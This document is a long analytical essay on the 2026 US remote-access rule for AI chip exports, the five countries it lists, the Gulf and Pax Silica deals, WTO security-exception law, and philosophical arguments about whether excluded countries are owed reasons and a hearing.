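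### Five countries on the list

BIS filed the replacement for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that it came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

The 2026 remote-access rule repeals the worldwide licence requirement, the three tiers and the control on exporting model weights. Polish, Swiss and Indian companies can again buy advanced chips without a licence for most purposes. BIS has restored the pre-2025 requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so Saudi Arabia and Vietnam still need permission but no longer have a published quota.

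The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of places that need a licence, even though Singapore belongs to the favoured group A:6. In the rule's summary, BIS describes the five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different tests, because a country's risk could be higher than normal and still low enough to accept. A government trying to get off the list would want to know which test it had to pass.

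The five countries also differ from one another, but BIS gave the same ground for all of them. Singapore is a trading hub, Malaysia has one of the fastest-growing data centre industries in the world, and Brazil is on another continent. Evidence about smuggling through one would not show much about the others.

Sellers who report their shipments do not need the new licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is an American company. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each wanted 5,000 H100s for data centres on the same road in Johor, Malaysia, Microsoft's supplier could file a report and ship the chips, while the Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply to BIS and wait.

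BIS could defend the exemption by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. That is reasonable, but it would also support some leniency for German or Japanese companies with good records, which the exemption does not cover. The exemption favours American ownership more than the 2025 rule did, since that rule let companies from every Tier 1 country apply to build abroad and limited American companies too.

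The list also affects chip designers. BIS has narrowed the ways a factory can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted when the chip's designer is located in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A Brazilian start-up that designs an advanced car processor and has it made in Taiwan may now find it harder to show that the chip is not meant for a data centre.

The Commerce Secretary can designate any country beyond the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary mentions no role for the country concerned in that consultation.

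BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It said it would consider:

- restrictions on the country's exports to the United States;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status in the export control system;
- penalties for the companies involved, including a place on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements.

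Restrictions on imports from a country would affect many businesses outside the chip trade. A Thai furniture maker could lose American customers because of a data centre it had no connection to. Which countries would face restrictions depends heavily on the meaning of "tolerate". The word plainly covers a government that knows about smuggling and does nothing. It might also cover one with too few inspectors to detect it, which would need help more than punishment.

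### Chinese customers in other countries' data centres

The rule gets its name from a different control, which covers renting computing power to Chinese companies. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import, as long as the chips had reached Malaysia lawfully.

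BIS now requires a licence when a seller knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. That threshold equals about 760 H100s (at about 15,800 TPP each), 330 B200s or 200 GB300s.

A data centre with 760 H100s is small by current standards, and the threshold is less than half of what a single Tier 2 buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the 2025 rule. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one.

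Crossing the threshold can affect many more chips than those rented to Chinese customers. If a data centre in Thailand has 10,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer, the licence requirement applies to advanced chips destined for that data centre, including those meant for Thai customers. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

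The requirement can also apply after delivery. If a data centre has no large Chinese customer when its chips arrive but takes one on later, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge the applications case by case.

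Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt. BIS considers them less dangerous than training advanced models. ByteDance might therefore be able to keep using Malaysian data centres to choose videos for TikTok users, but it could not use the exemption to train a large language model there.

This control applies to data centres in any country outside the United States. A German operator with a large Chinese customer needs a licence just as a Malaysian one does, and American ownership does not remove the requirement. Operators know what triggers the control because they can count the chips they rent out and check who owns the customer, though the check may be hard if the customer hides its ownership. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers is not subject to this control, but it still needs a licence for its chips because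 it is in Malaysia.

### Comments after the rule was in force

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment. The public, including foreign governments and companies, can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS might amend the rule in response, but suppliers to those governments and companies need licences in the meantime.

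The 2025 diffusion rule was also an interim final rule, but it gave companies four months between its release and the main compliance date, so governments could object before the quotas took effect. Malaysia had three days between the filing of the 2026 rule and its start, though BIS allowed 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

The risk of stockpiling, which BIS had cited in defence of the 2022 controls, would justify starting these controls at once. BIS could still hear from the five governments soon afterwards and promise to review the list by a fixed date.

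### The two rules side by side

| | 2025 diffusion rule | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | For Tier 1, measures against diversion and a suitable technology "ecosystem" | For the five countries, a "higher-than-normal" or "unacceptable" risk of diversion |
| Reasons given for each country | None published | The same ground for all five |
| Country caps | 790 million TPP for each Tier 2 country for 2025 through 2027, with a possible doubling | None; sellers need licences unless an exemption applies |
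| Ways to improve status | A higher cap in return for government assurances; no published route to Tier 1 | No steps for removal in the rule's summary, which warns of downgrades |

The new rule burdens far fewer countries than the old one, which put well over a hundred in Tier 2, most of them without any suggestion that they had done something wrong. Nearly all the countries that could buy freely before 2025 can do so again, which is an improvement for Poland and Portugal.

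The change is less welcome for the five named countries. Under the 2025 rule, Malaysia would have had a cap, but it would have known the cap's size, and BIS would have presumed approval up to it. A Malaysian university could have bought 1,000 H100s without a licence. Now its supplier apparently needs one, since the only licence exception from the 2025 rule that Morrison Foerster describe as surviving is for manufacturing. BIS has also said that chips sent to Malaysia are unusually likely to be diverted to unauthorised users, which it never said about Tier 2 as a whole. Malaysia could try to disprove that if it knew which shipments BIS had in mind.

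The five governments can infer from the warning about evasion that stricter enforcement would at least protect them from further penalties. It is harder to tell whether it would get them off the list, since Malaysia was named despite its permit requirement.

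## The view that a country may choose its customers and bargain over terms

In complaining about the 2026 list, Malaysia assumes that Washington owed it something. Many people would deny this because they think a government may decide which foreigners can buy its country's strategic technology, much as it decides which foreigners can settle there. On their view, a country refused access should make a better offer instead of asking for a hearing. The Trump administration has acted roughly in line with this view since it abandoned the tiers, and there is a respectable moral and legal case for doing so.

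### Whom a state answers to

Defenders of this view see nothing wrong with the fact that Americans who dislike the chip controls can vote against the president who imposed them, while Calverans cannot. The US government taxes Americans, can send them to prison and claims to act in their name. It does none of this to Calverans, who have their own government to look after their interests.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel developed this thought into a theory in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey rules that most of them never chose and cannot easily escape. It also claims to make those rules on their behalf, so in a sense citizens jointly make the laws they live under. Nagel argued that citizens can therefore demand a justification for arrangements that leave them worse off than their fellow citizens, but that outsiders cannot, because nobody asks them to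 accept those arrangements as their own.

In Nagel's example of immigration, a state keeps foreigners out by force but does not ask them to uphold its border laws. Nagel thought the state must respect their basic rights but need not show that it gave their interests equal weight. An export refusal looks similar, because Washington stops the chips from reaching Calvera without asking Calverans to endorse the decision.

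Michael Blake reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001). He began with the idea that all people are entitled to run their own lives, so anyone who coerces them needs a justification those people could accept. A state constantly coerces its residents through its courts, taxes and property law. Because these institutions largely determine who gets what, residents can demand a justification for the resulting inequality. A foreigner is not under that system, so merely having less than an American does not entitle them to demand the same justification.

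Nagel still accepted a duty to relieve extreme need anywhere, and Blake thought everyone was owed the conditions for an independent life, which severe poverty destroys. Refusing to sell AI chips would rarely breach either duty. If Calvera's hospitals can rent the computing they need from abroad, the lack of a 10,000-chip data centre does not put their patients in extreme need.

Defenders can add that nobody outside the United States already had a claim to the chips. Calvera did not design them or pay for the research, and a refusal leaves it no worse off than if Nvidia had never existed. This argument slightly overstates the case, because the chips are only partly American. Taiwanese factories make them using Dutch machines, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands a claim and something to bargain with, but Calvera has no such role.

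The moral argument works better against a right to the chips than against a right to an explanation. Nagel and Blake were mainly asking whether rich countries must reduce inequality across borders, which would be a much larger obligation than explaining a licence refusal. Someone could agree with both and still think that Calvera should be told why it was turned down. Blake's theory could also count against defenders, because it implies that the United States owes outsiders a justification if it coerces them. Whether it owes one here depends largely on whether controlling a Korean company's sale of a Taiwanese chip counts as coercion.

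### What trade law lets a state decide for itself

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, forbids most export restrictions other than taxes. It also requires each member to treat exports to all other members alike. At first sight, requiring a licence for chip exports to Malaysia but not to Poland appears to break both rules.

Article XXI of the treaty contains a security exception that lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action falls under one of a few headings. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and action taken in wartime or "other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests, which can help a government that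 does not want to explain a refusal.

The United States has long argued that each member is the sole judge of its own security. In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing, and the parties to the treaty rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. For the next 70 years, no panel, the small group of experts that decides a trade dispute, issued a binding interpretation of the treaty's security exception.

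The case that changed this was *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), brought at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the treaty. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to central Asia, and argued that the panel could not review a security decision. The panel disagreed and divided the exception into parts:

- The panel decides for itself whether there is an emergency. It defined one broadly enough to include armed conflict, a serious crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
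- The member decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
- The member also decides whether its measure is necessary, provided there is a plausible connection between the measure and the interest.

Russia won because it was plainly in a serious conflict with Ukraine and the transit ban was plausibly connected to that conflict. A government can easily meet this test, but it could fail by refusing to explain itself at all.

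Later panels showed that a government could also lose. In a 2020 case brought by Qatar, a panel applied the same wording in the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. It accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, as part of cutting off contact with Qatar, but saw no plausible security reason for failing to prosecute a pirate television service. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel that month rejected an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. The panel held that an emergency meant something close to a breakdown in relations, and that the tension over Hong Kong fell short.

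The Biden administration said it would not let WTO panels second-guess its security decisions. It also appealed the rulings, which kept them from becoming binding until the appeals are decided. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members.

China asked for consultations over the American chip controls in December 2022, the first stage of a WTO case. The United States agreed to talk but said the matter was not open to review. By 2025 China had still not asked for a panel. It would gain little from a ruling that Washington could block indefinitely by appealing. China also restricts exports of strategic materials on security grounds, so a narrow reading of the WTO's security exception might be used against its own controls.

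Malaysia might have a more interesting case than China. A panel would probably accept that licensing chip sales to Malaysia has a plausible connection with keeping chips out of China. The United States would find it harder to persuade the panel that its relations with China were near a breakdown, because Washington was approving sales of H200 chips to Chinese customers and taking a 25 per cent cut. It could rely instead on the heading about military supply, but it would then have to connect the chips to a military establishment. The old cap on chip sales to Poland would have been even harder to defend, at least insofar as it was meant to keep frontier training in the United States.

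None of this would have got Malaysia any chips, because the United States could have appealed. Defenders are right that, in practice, the law leaves the decision to the United States. But the panels' reasoning gives less support to the idea that a state may restrict trade on security grounds without explaining why.

### What the Gulf states got

Defenders say that if courts and treaties offer excluded countries little, bargaining can protect them instead. A buyer with something to offer may do much better than a general rule would allow, as the Gulf states did.

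In May 2025, the same week BIS announced the repeal of the tiers, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with Washington's. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

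The first approvals for local companies were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 60,000 TPP per chip, each company could buy up to 2,100 million TPP, more than two and a half times the old cap for a whole country. That is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, a third more than the rule would have let an approved Tier 2 company hold by the end of 2025.

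BIS went further in July 2026, when it moved the UAE to a more favourable country group. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as free access for Emirati AI companies, though most still need a licence or a special approval. G42 got the best terms. It may buy the most advanced chips without limit but must become American within nine months, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. Critics worried that G42 would rent the computing power to Chinese customers, a loophole that the 2026 remote-access rule has since narrowed.

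The UAE won unlimited supply for G42, its leading AI company, by agreeing that the company would stop being Emirati. That is a strange condition if the aim of the bargain was to give the Emirates computing power of their own, although the data centres will still be in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati hospitals and ministries can use them.

Qatar reached a separate arrangement later. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an article on a software company's blog, reports a total of up to 300,000 chips through 2028. About 100,000 would go to Qai, a Qatari AI company, and 200,000 to data centres run by American companies. If Qai's chips were all GB300s, they would provide more than seven times the computing power allowed under the old cap for an entire country. Qatar's total is the least certain of the Gulf figures because Washington has not published all the terms.

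EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that the 5-gigawatt campus announced for Abu Dhabi was still at an early stage in October 2026. G42 planned a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE, and expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating before the end of the year. If each GB300 and its supporting equipment use about 2 kilowatts, 200 megawatts would run roughly 100,000 chips. That would be a very large data centre, but only 4 per cent of the planned campus.

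The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain was also expanding, and that 50 of its 84 new megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. By the same rough arithmetic, the remaining 34 megawatts would run about 17,000 GB300s. So in both Saudi Arabia and Qatar, a large share of the computing power would serve or belong to Americans.

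The Gulf governments have also tied themselves to one supplier. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes their plans as a huge bet on Nvidia and warns that turmoil at the company could complicate them. A country that bargains its way to access still depends on the seller's business staying sound and on the American government continuing to allow the sales.

### An export programme and a club

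Most countries cannot match the Gulf's investments. The Trump administration has two schemes that might give them another way in.

The American AI Exports Program began with a July 2025 executive order that told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Each group has to name the countries it wants to sell to. If officials choose its package as a priority, the group can get diplomatic help and apply for federal loans, guarantees and other financing.

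This could matter a good deal to a country that has many uses for AI but cannot afford a data centre. A Kenyan health ministry, for instance, might get a working system on credit instead of assembling one itself. But the programme starts with American sellers, and a government that no group wants to sell to cannot apply. The order did not promise any country a quantity of chips. Companies in the programme must also comply with the export controls, so a package for Malaysia would still need a licence.

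The other scheme is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative for cooperation on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. It began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) reports that it had seven initial signatories, and that India joined in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. By June the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told IANS that Pax Silica was meant to be "a two-way street".

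The initiative looks like an offer of access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a complete reversal of the diffusion rule, because its declaration refers to giving trusted partners the full range of AI technology. Carnegie also noted in March 2026 that the initiative had no licensing requirements yet. That made joining easier, but it also meant that members had not been promised any licences.

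The funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or how much had been spent. The department also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. By mid-November, the outlet had found no confirmed recipient. The system might eventually help countries prove where their chips went, which would be more useful to Malaysia than another declaration.

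Members have to give something in return. In August 2026, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* reported that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese one. For a country like Calvera, which trades heavily with both the United States and China, choosing could cost more than the chips are worth.

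The burden can also fall on people who took no part in the negotiations. The Philippines agreed to host an industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the hub as American officials and their partners signed a new declaration in San Francisco. Defenders could say that Filipinos should take this up with their own government, as Nagel's theory would suggest. But the theory gives Filipinos little help if their government needs Washington's goodwill more than it fears its voters.

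### Singapore signed on a Sunday

The five countries that BIS listed in November 2026 all had at least one agreement with Washington. If bargaining protects countries, those agreements should have helped them.

| Country | Agreements before the listing | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004; Pax Silica declarations of 2025 and 2026 | Tariffs, services and investment; AI supply chains |
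| Malaysia | Trade agreement signed in October 2025 | Tariffs, purchases of American goods, export controls |
| Indonesia | Trade framework of July 2025; agreement signed in February 2026 | Tariffs, purchases, export controls |
| Thailand | Trade framework of October 2025 | Tariffs, purchases, export controls |
| Brazil | Economic cooperation agreement of 2011, expanded in 2020; space technology agreement of 2019 | Customs and regulation; rocket launches |

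Singapore is the hardest case for defenders of this view. On Sunday 15 November 2026, it and nine other countries, including the United States, signed the San Francisco declaration on securing the technology behind AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the new rule is dated the same day. By Thursday, sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore.

Of the five listed countries, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) names only Singapore as a member of Pax Silica. Singapore is wealthy, had been a member from the start, had a free trade agreement with the United States, and had hosted American warships for decades. One problem with bargaining is that it favours rich countries. Another is that even a rich and friendly country could keep its side of every arrangement and still be listed.

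Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand bargained mainly over tariffs. Trump had threatened them with rates of 25, 32 and 36 per cent and settled on 19 per cent for each. In return they offered better terms for American goods and, among other things, cooperation on export controls. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed its agreement, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them, and the tariff concession lost much of its value. None of the three arrangements appears to contain an American promise to keep selling AI chips. The three countries' promises to help with export controls may have benefited Washington more than the countries themselves.

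Brazil's agreements had even less to do with chips. The 2019 agreement protects American rocket technology at a Brazilian launch site. It shows that the two governments could agree on detailed safeguards for sensitive equipment when both wanted to, but it did not entitle Brazil to similar terms for computing.

The UAE had offered military cooperation and huge investments, and it got a better country group. Washington never published what a country had to offer for this, so it is hard to conclude that the five simply offered too little. It is also not obvious that the UAE posed a smaller diversion risk than Singapore. Critics of the July decision worried that Chinese customers would rent Emirati chips. When countries bargain for access, they gain by offering whatever the powerful side wants at the time, and low risk is only one of those things.

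Poor countries have the more basic problem of having little to bargain with. Haiti, one of the barred countries, has no sovereign wealth fund and no major port to inspect. It could promise to guard any chips carefully, but it would have trouble getting a meeting to make the offer. Nagel observed that tax and property law can correct unfair results from contracts within a country, but that contracts between states have no such legal background, so nothing guarantees that their terms are just. Someone who relies on Nagel to show that Washington does not owe other countries equal treatment cannot also claim that whatever those countries agree to will be fair.

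Washington can also gain leverage in negotiations with each country by tightening its licensing rules, as the law firm Steptoe (2025) predicted when the administration dropped the tiers. A licence requirement can then serve as both a security measure and a bargaining tool, and the other country cannot tell whether Washington is asking it to fix a security problem or to offer concessions in exchange for looser restrictions. Steptoe also expected a patchwork of deals to make enforcement harder and diversion to China easier.

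### What the defenders can answer

Defenders can reasonably say that Washington broke no promise to Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called the first Pax Silica declaration non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The later declaration set up working groups, including one on technology security, and left open how members would carry out their commitments. Because Singapore signed a statement about protecting AI technology, it has little basis for objecting when the United States starts to protect that technology.

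The rule also followed allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its subsidiary there found server racks with the chips missing. If even part of the allegation is true, a free trade agreement with Singapore is no reason for Washington to ignore it. The allegations do not explain Brazil's treatment or show that the Singaporean government was at fault, but they are a better reason for a licence requirement than a lack of generosity would be.

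The listing did not end the bargaining. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in San Francisco on 17 November, and *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that the government wanted "trusted access" for legitimate companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore were using their chips, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Such inspections could persuade BIS to approve licences quickly. It would be premature to say in early December that Singapore had bargained and lost.

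Defenders can also argue on grounds of fairness that the diffusion rule's uniform cap treated countries equally, in a sense, but suited almost none of them. Under separate deals, a country can ask for 100,000 chips if it wants them, and can usually buy 500 without asking. Few countries wanted anything close to a full quota, so unequal bargaining power over very large orders may not have affected most of them much.

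Smaller countries also have some leverage because Washington fears losing them to China. Steptoe recorded the complaint that the tiers would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers, and Carnegie warned in 2026 that American technology would have to compete with homegrown systems in countries such as India. A seller with rivals has to treat its customers reasonably well, but this protection depends on how good the alternatives are. It is weakest for a buyer that needs the most advanced American chips, especially if Washington makes that buyer give up the Chinese alternative to get them.

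These answers are enough to defend Washington's freedom to refuse a sale. They are less convincing as a reason for withholding an explanation, because bargaining works badly when one side does not know what the other wants. Wong offered inspections, which may have been the right offer if BIS was worried about Megaspeed. But if BIS was worried about weak customs checks or Chinese-owned companies in general, Singapore might have done better to offer something else, and Washington would have got more of what it wanted by saying so.

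## The view that excluded countries are owed reasons and a hearing

Some philosophers and lawyers think people are entitled to an explanation, and often a hearing, from a foreign government whose decisions shape their lives. This is a stronger claim than that explaining the 2026 list might have served American interests, because the United States can neglect its own interests without wronging anyone. The main arguments for this entitlement predate the chip controls, and they support different demands when applied to a Tier 2 country.

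### Reasons that a Portuguese engineer could accept

The German philosopher Rainer Forst builds his theory on a single right, which belongs to individuals. Forst (2001), in *Towards a critical theory of transnational justice*, calls it a right to reciprocal and general justification and applies it both within states and between them. In outline, the argument is:

1. Everyone is entitled not to live under rules that nobody can justify to them as an equal.
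2. A justification must be reciprocal. Whoever offers it may not claim what they would deny to others, or assume that others share their interests.
3. It must also be general, which means it has to answer the objections of everyone affected.
4. People subject to a rule can therefore demand reasons for it that they could not reasonably reject, even if the rule comes from abroad.

Portugal was in Tier 2, while Spain was in Tier 1. Suppose a Portuguese engineer asks why. BIS could answer that the United States wanted to keep frontier training in the country. The engineer could reasonably reject this reason, because Americans would not accept it from another country. If the Netherlands withheld its chip-making machines to keep American factories a generation behind, the US government would hardly consider the Dutch wish to lead a good reason.

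BIS could answer instead that chips sold in Portugal were likely to reach the Chinese military. This is a better reason, since the engineer would also want protection from a hostile army. But the claim has to be true, and the risk has to be greater in Portugal than in Spain.

The engineer cannot block the rule just by disliking it. A review of Forst's book *The Right to Justification* describes the right as a qualified veto, so an objection has to pass the same test as the rule. The objection "My company would earn less" fails if the engineer is putting profits ahead of other people's safety.

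In later work on basic rights, Forst wants a social order to be justifiable both in actual procedures and in our best judgement of the reasons. If the same standard applies to chip controls, BIS would fail it by keeping a good reason private, or by holding a hearing and then giving a bad reason.

How much this view requires depends on what is at stake. Forst reserves the strictest test for matters that determine a person's basic standing. A quota of 50,000 chips probably doesn't meet that description, but living under a permanent ranking of countries with no way to question it might.

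Someone who agrees with Nagel that only fellow citizens can demand justification from one another will reject the whole approach. Forst (2011), in *Transnational Justice and Democracy*, answers that the link between democracy and a people organised within a state is a dogma. Even if Forst is right, the approach covers the engineer only if the engineer is subject to the American rule in the relevant sense. Someone who sees the controls as a mere refusal to sell will deny this.

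Forst also has critics who agree that giving reasons matters. Besch argues in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* that Forst defines reciprocity in a way that undermines his own requirement. Even if Besch is wrong, it is hard to say what nobody could reasonably reject when informed people disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. BIS and the engineer might each think the other unreasonable. The test is better at ruling out bad reasons, such as a bare wish to stay ahead, than at settling close cases.

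### Poland and the trustees of humanity

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli professor of international law, compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate bounded by rivers or deserts. He likens states today to families in a crowded high-rise with two hundred apartments and no way to move out.

In *AJIL Symposium* (2013), his own summary of the article, Benvenisti gives three grounds for thinking that governments owe something to people outside their borders. One is self-determination, because people cannot run their own lives if foreigners make the decisions that matter and never hear from them. Another is the equal moral worth of all individuals, which obliges a government to justify treating non-nationals differently. He also holds that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state must explain its exclusive use of part of it. Benvenisti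 concludes that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own people. They may still put their citizens first, but they have at least these duties:

- to consider the interests of foreigners when making policy;
- to give those affected a voice in the decision;
- to accommodate foreign interests when doing so costs the state nothing, and to bear some cost in a catastrophe.

Poland's case rests mainly on self-determination. Under the 2025 rule, officials in Washington would have decided how large a data centre a Polish company could build in Poland. The argument about the earth helps less. It may give humanity some claim to the minerals in a chip, but a claim to the chip's design would need another argument.

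On these terms, BIS would have had to assess how the cap would affect Poland, listen to Polish objections before setting it, and drop any restriction that gained the United States nothing. It could then have imposed the cap even if Poland still objected.

Benvenisti's duty to make costless concessions may require almost nothing. Each country outside Tier 1 had a reason to offer Washington something in exchange for better access. If losing that leverage counts as a cost, no concession is costless. The duty can require wider access only if a state may not count the advantage it gets from excluding people as a reason to keep excluding them.

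Christopher McCrudden (2013), a human rights lawyer writing in *AJIL Symposium*, objects that Benvenisti supports equal moral worth mostly by citing philosophers who believe in it, and that a duty about the world's resources does not obviously follow from it. He also finds no historical evidence that humanity collectively assigned territory to states. Benvenisti could give up the historical claim without much loss, because his point about self-determination applies to Poland however Poland and the United States came to exist.

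McCrudden's worry about scope is harder to answer. The duties cover any decision that might harm someone abroad, and they bind Haiti towards Americans as well as the United States towards Haitians. A strong state could exploit this. Washington might insist that Malaysia hear American objections before buying chips from Huawei, and Malaysia would find those objections much harder to ignore than BIS would find Malaysia's. Benvenisti replies that the doctrine mainly limits powerful countries, since they make most of the decisions that affect people elsewhere. He is probably right that the duties would fall most often on powerful countries, but those countries could still use the duties against others more effectively than weaker countries could.

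The word "trustee" has a bad history. At the Berlin Conference of 1885, European powers divided up Africa while professing concern for the well-being of its inhabitants. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, keeps the word partly because of that record. He argues that we ask trustees to account for their actions because we have no good reason to trust them. His version also lets foreigners take part in the state's decisions, without having the state manage theirs.

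The idea has gained some legal support. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads the opinion as supporting his view that governments' responsibilities are not purely domestic. But the court was writing about fairness between generations, so its opinion does little to establish that Poland, for example, has a right to comment on chip quotas.

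American practice is a more immediate obstacle. *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (Opinio Juris, 2013) describes a hypothetical "international impact statement", modelled on the environmental studies that American agencies must write before large projects. An agency would have to describe its policy's effects abroad but could still adopt the policy. The article calls such a requirement implausible, especially in foreign policy and defence, and adds that foreign companies, governments and campaign groups already get a hearing in Washington by lobbying.

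Poland can lobby through its embassy, and lobbying gives officials information. But officials have no duty to answer a lobbyist's arguments, and access to them depends on money and connections. A statement on Poland would have required someone at BIS to write down why the cap was worth the burden it placed on Poles. That seems a modest requirement for an agency that wrote detailed rules for converting chips into quotas.

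### What shrimp exporters won from the United States

Lawyers have approached the problem from the other end, by looking at procedures that already exist. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, collected cases in which officials regulate people beyond their own country and have to explain themselves. They partly describe a body of law and partly recommend one. Their reasoning can be put this way:

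1. Officials who make detailed rules and decide particular cases should be transparent, let affected people take part, give reasons, obey the law and face review.
2. Many such decisions now cross borders, including those of a national agency that regulates activity taking place mostly elsewhere.
3. Elections and courts in the agency's own country do not reliably make it answer to the foreigners it affects.
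4. Similar standards should therefore apply to these decisions, with adjustments for the setting.

BIS fits the description of a national agency regulating activity elsewhere, since it claims authority over a Korean company's sale of a Taiwanese chip. It fits the formal definition less well. Kingsbury and his colleagues' definition includes national regulators that operate "with reference to an international intergovernmental regime", but Washington drew up the 2025 tiers without one. BIS could therefore argue that the definition doesn't cover it, though it would be odd if an agency could escape the duty to explain by not consulting anyone.

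Their most useful case involves Malaysia and Thailand, two of the countries that BIS listed in 2026. In the 1990s the United States barred shrimp from countries that did not do enough to protect sea turtles from fishing nets, and Malaysia and Thailand were among the four countries that complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body found that American officials had given the exporting countries no "formal opportunity to be heard, or to respond to any arguments" against them, and required the United States to provide one. Kingsbury and colleagues note that the ruling also mentioned an entitlement to review by national authorities.

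Malaysia could make nearly the same complaint about its place on the chip list, but it could not rely on the ruling alone. The Appellate Body was applying the treaty's general exceptions, which forbid arbitrary discrimination, and the security exception contains no such condition. The turtle case does not establish a legal right to a hearing about chips, but it shows that an American agency can hear foreign governments about a trade restriction while keeping it in place.

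The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, offers a closer model for a list of countries. It has let governments, including non-members, comment before it put them on its list of uncooperative countries. Like BIS, it was judging whether a country's controls were good enough to stop something from passing through. Athletes accused of doping have stronger protections, since they are entitled to a written decision with reasons and can appeal to an independent court. By contrast, the explanation Malaysia received was a phrase about diversion that was also applied to Brazil.

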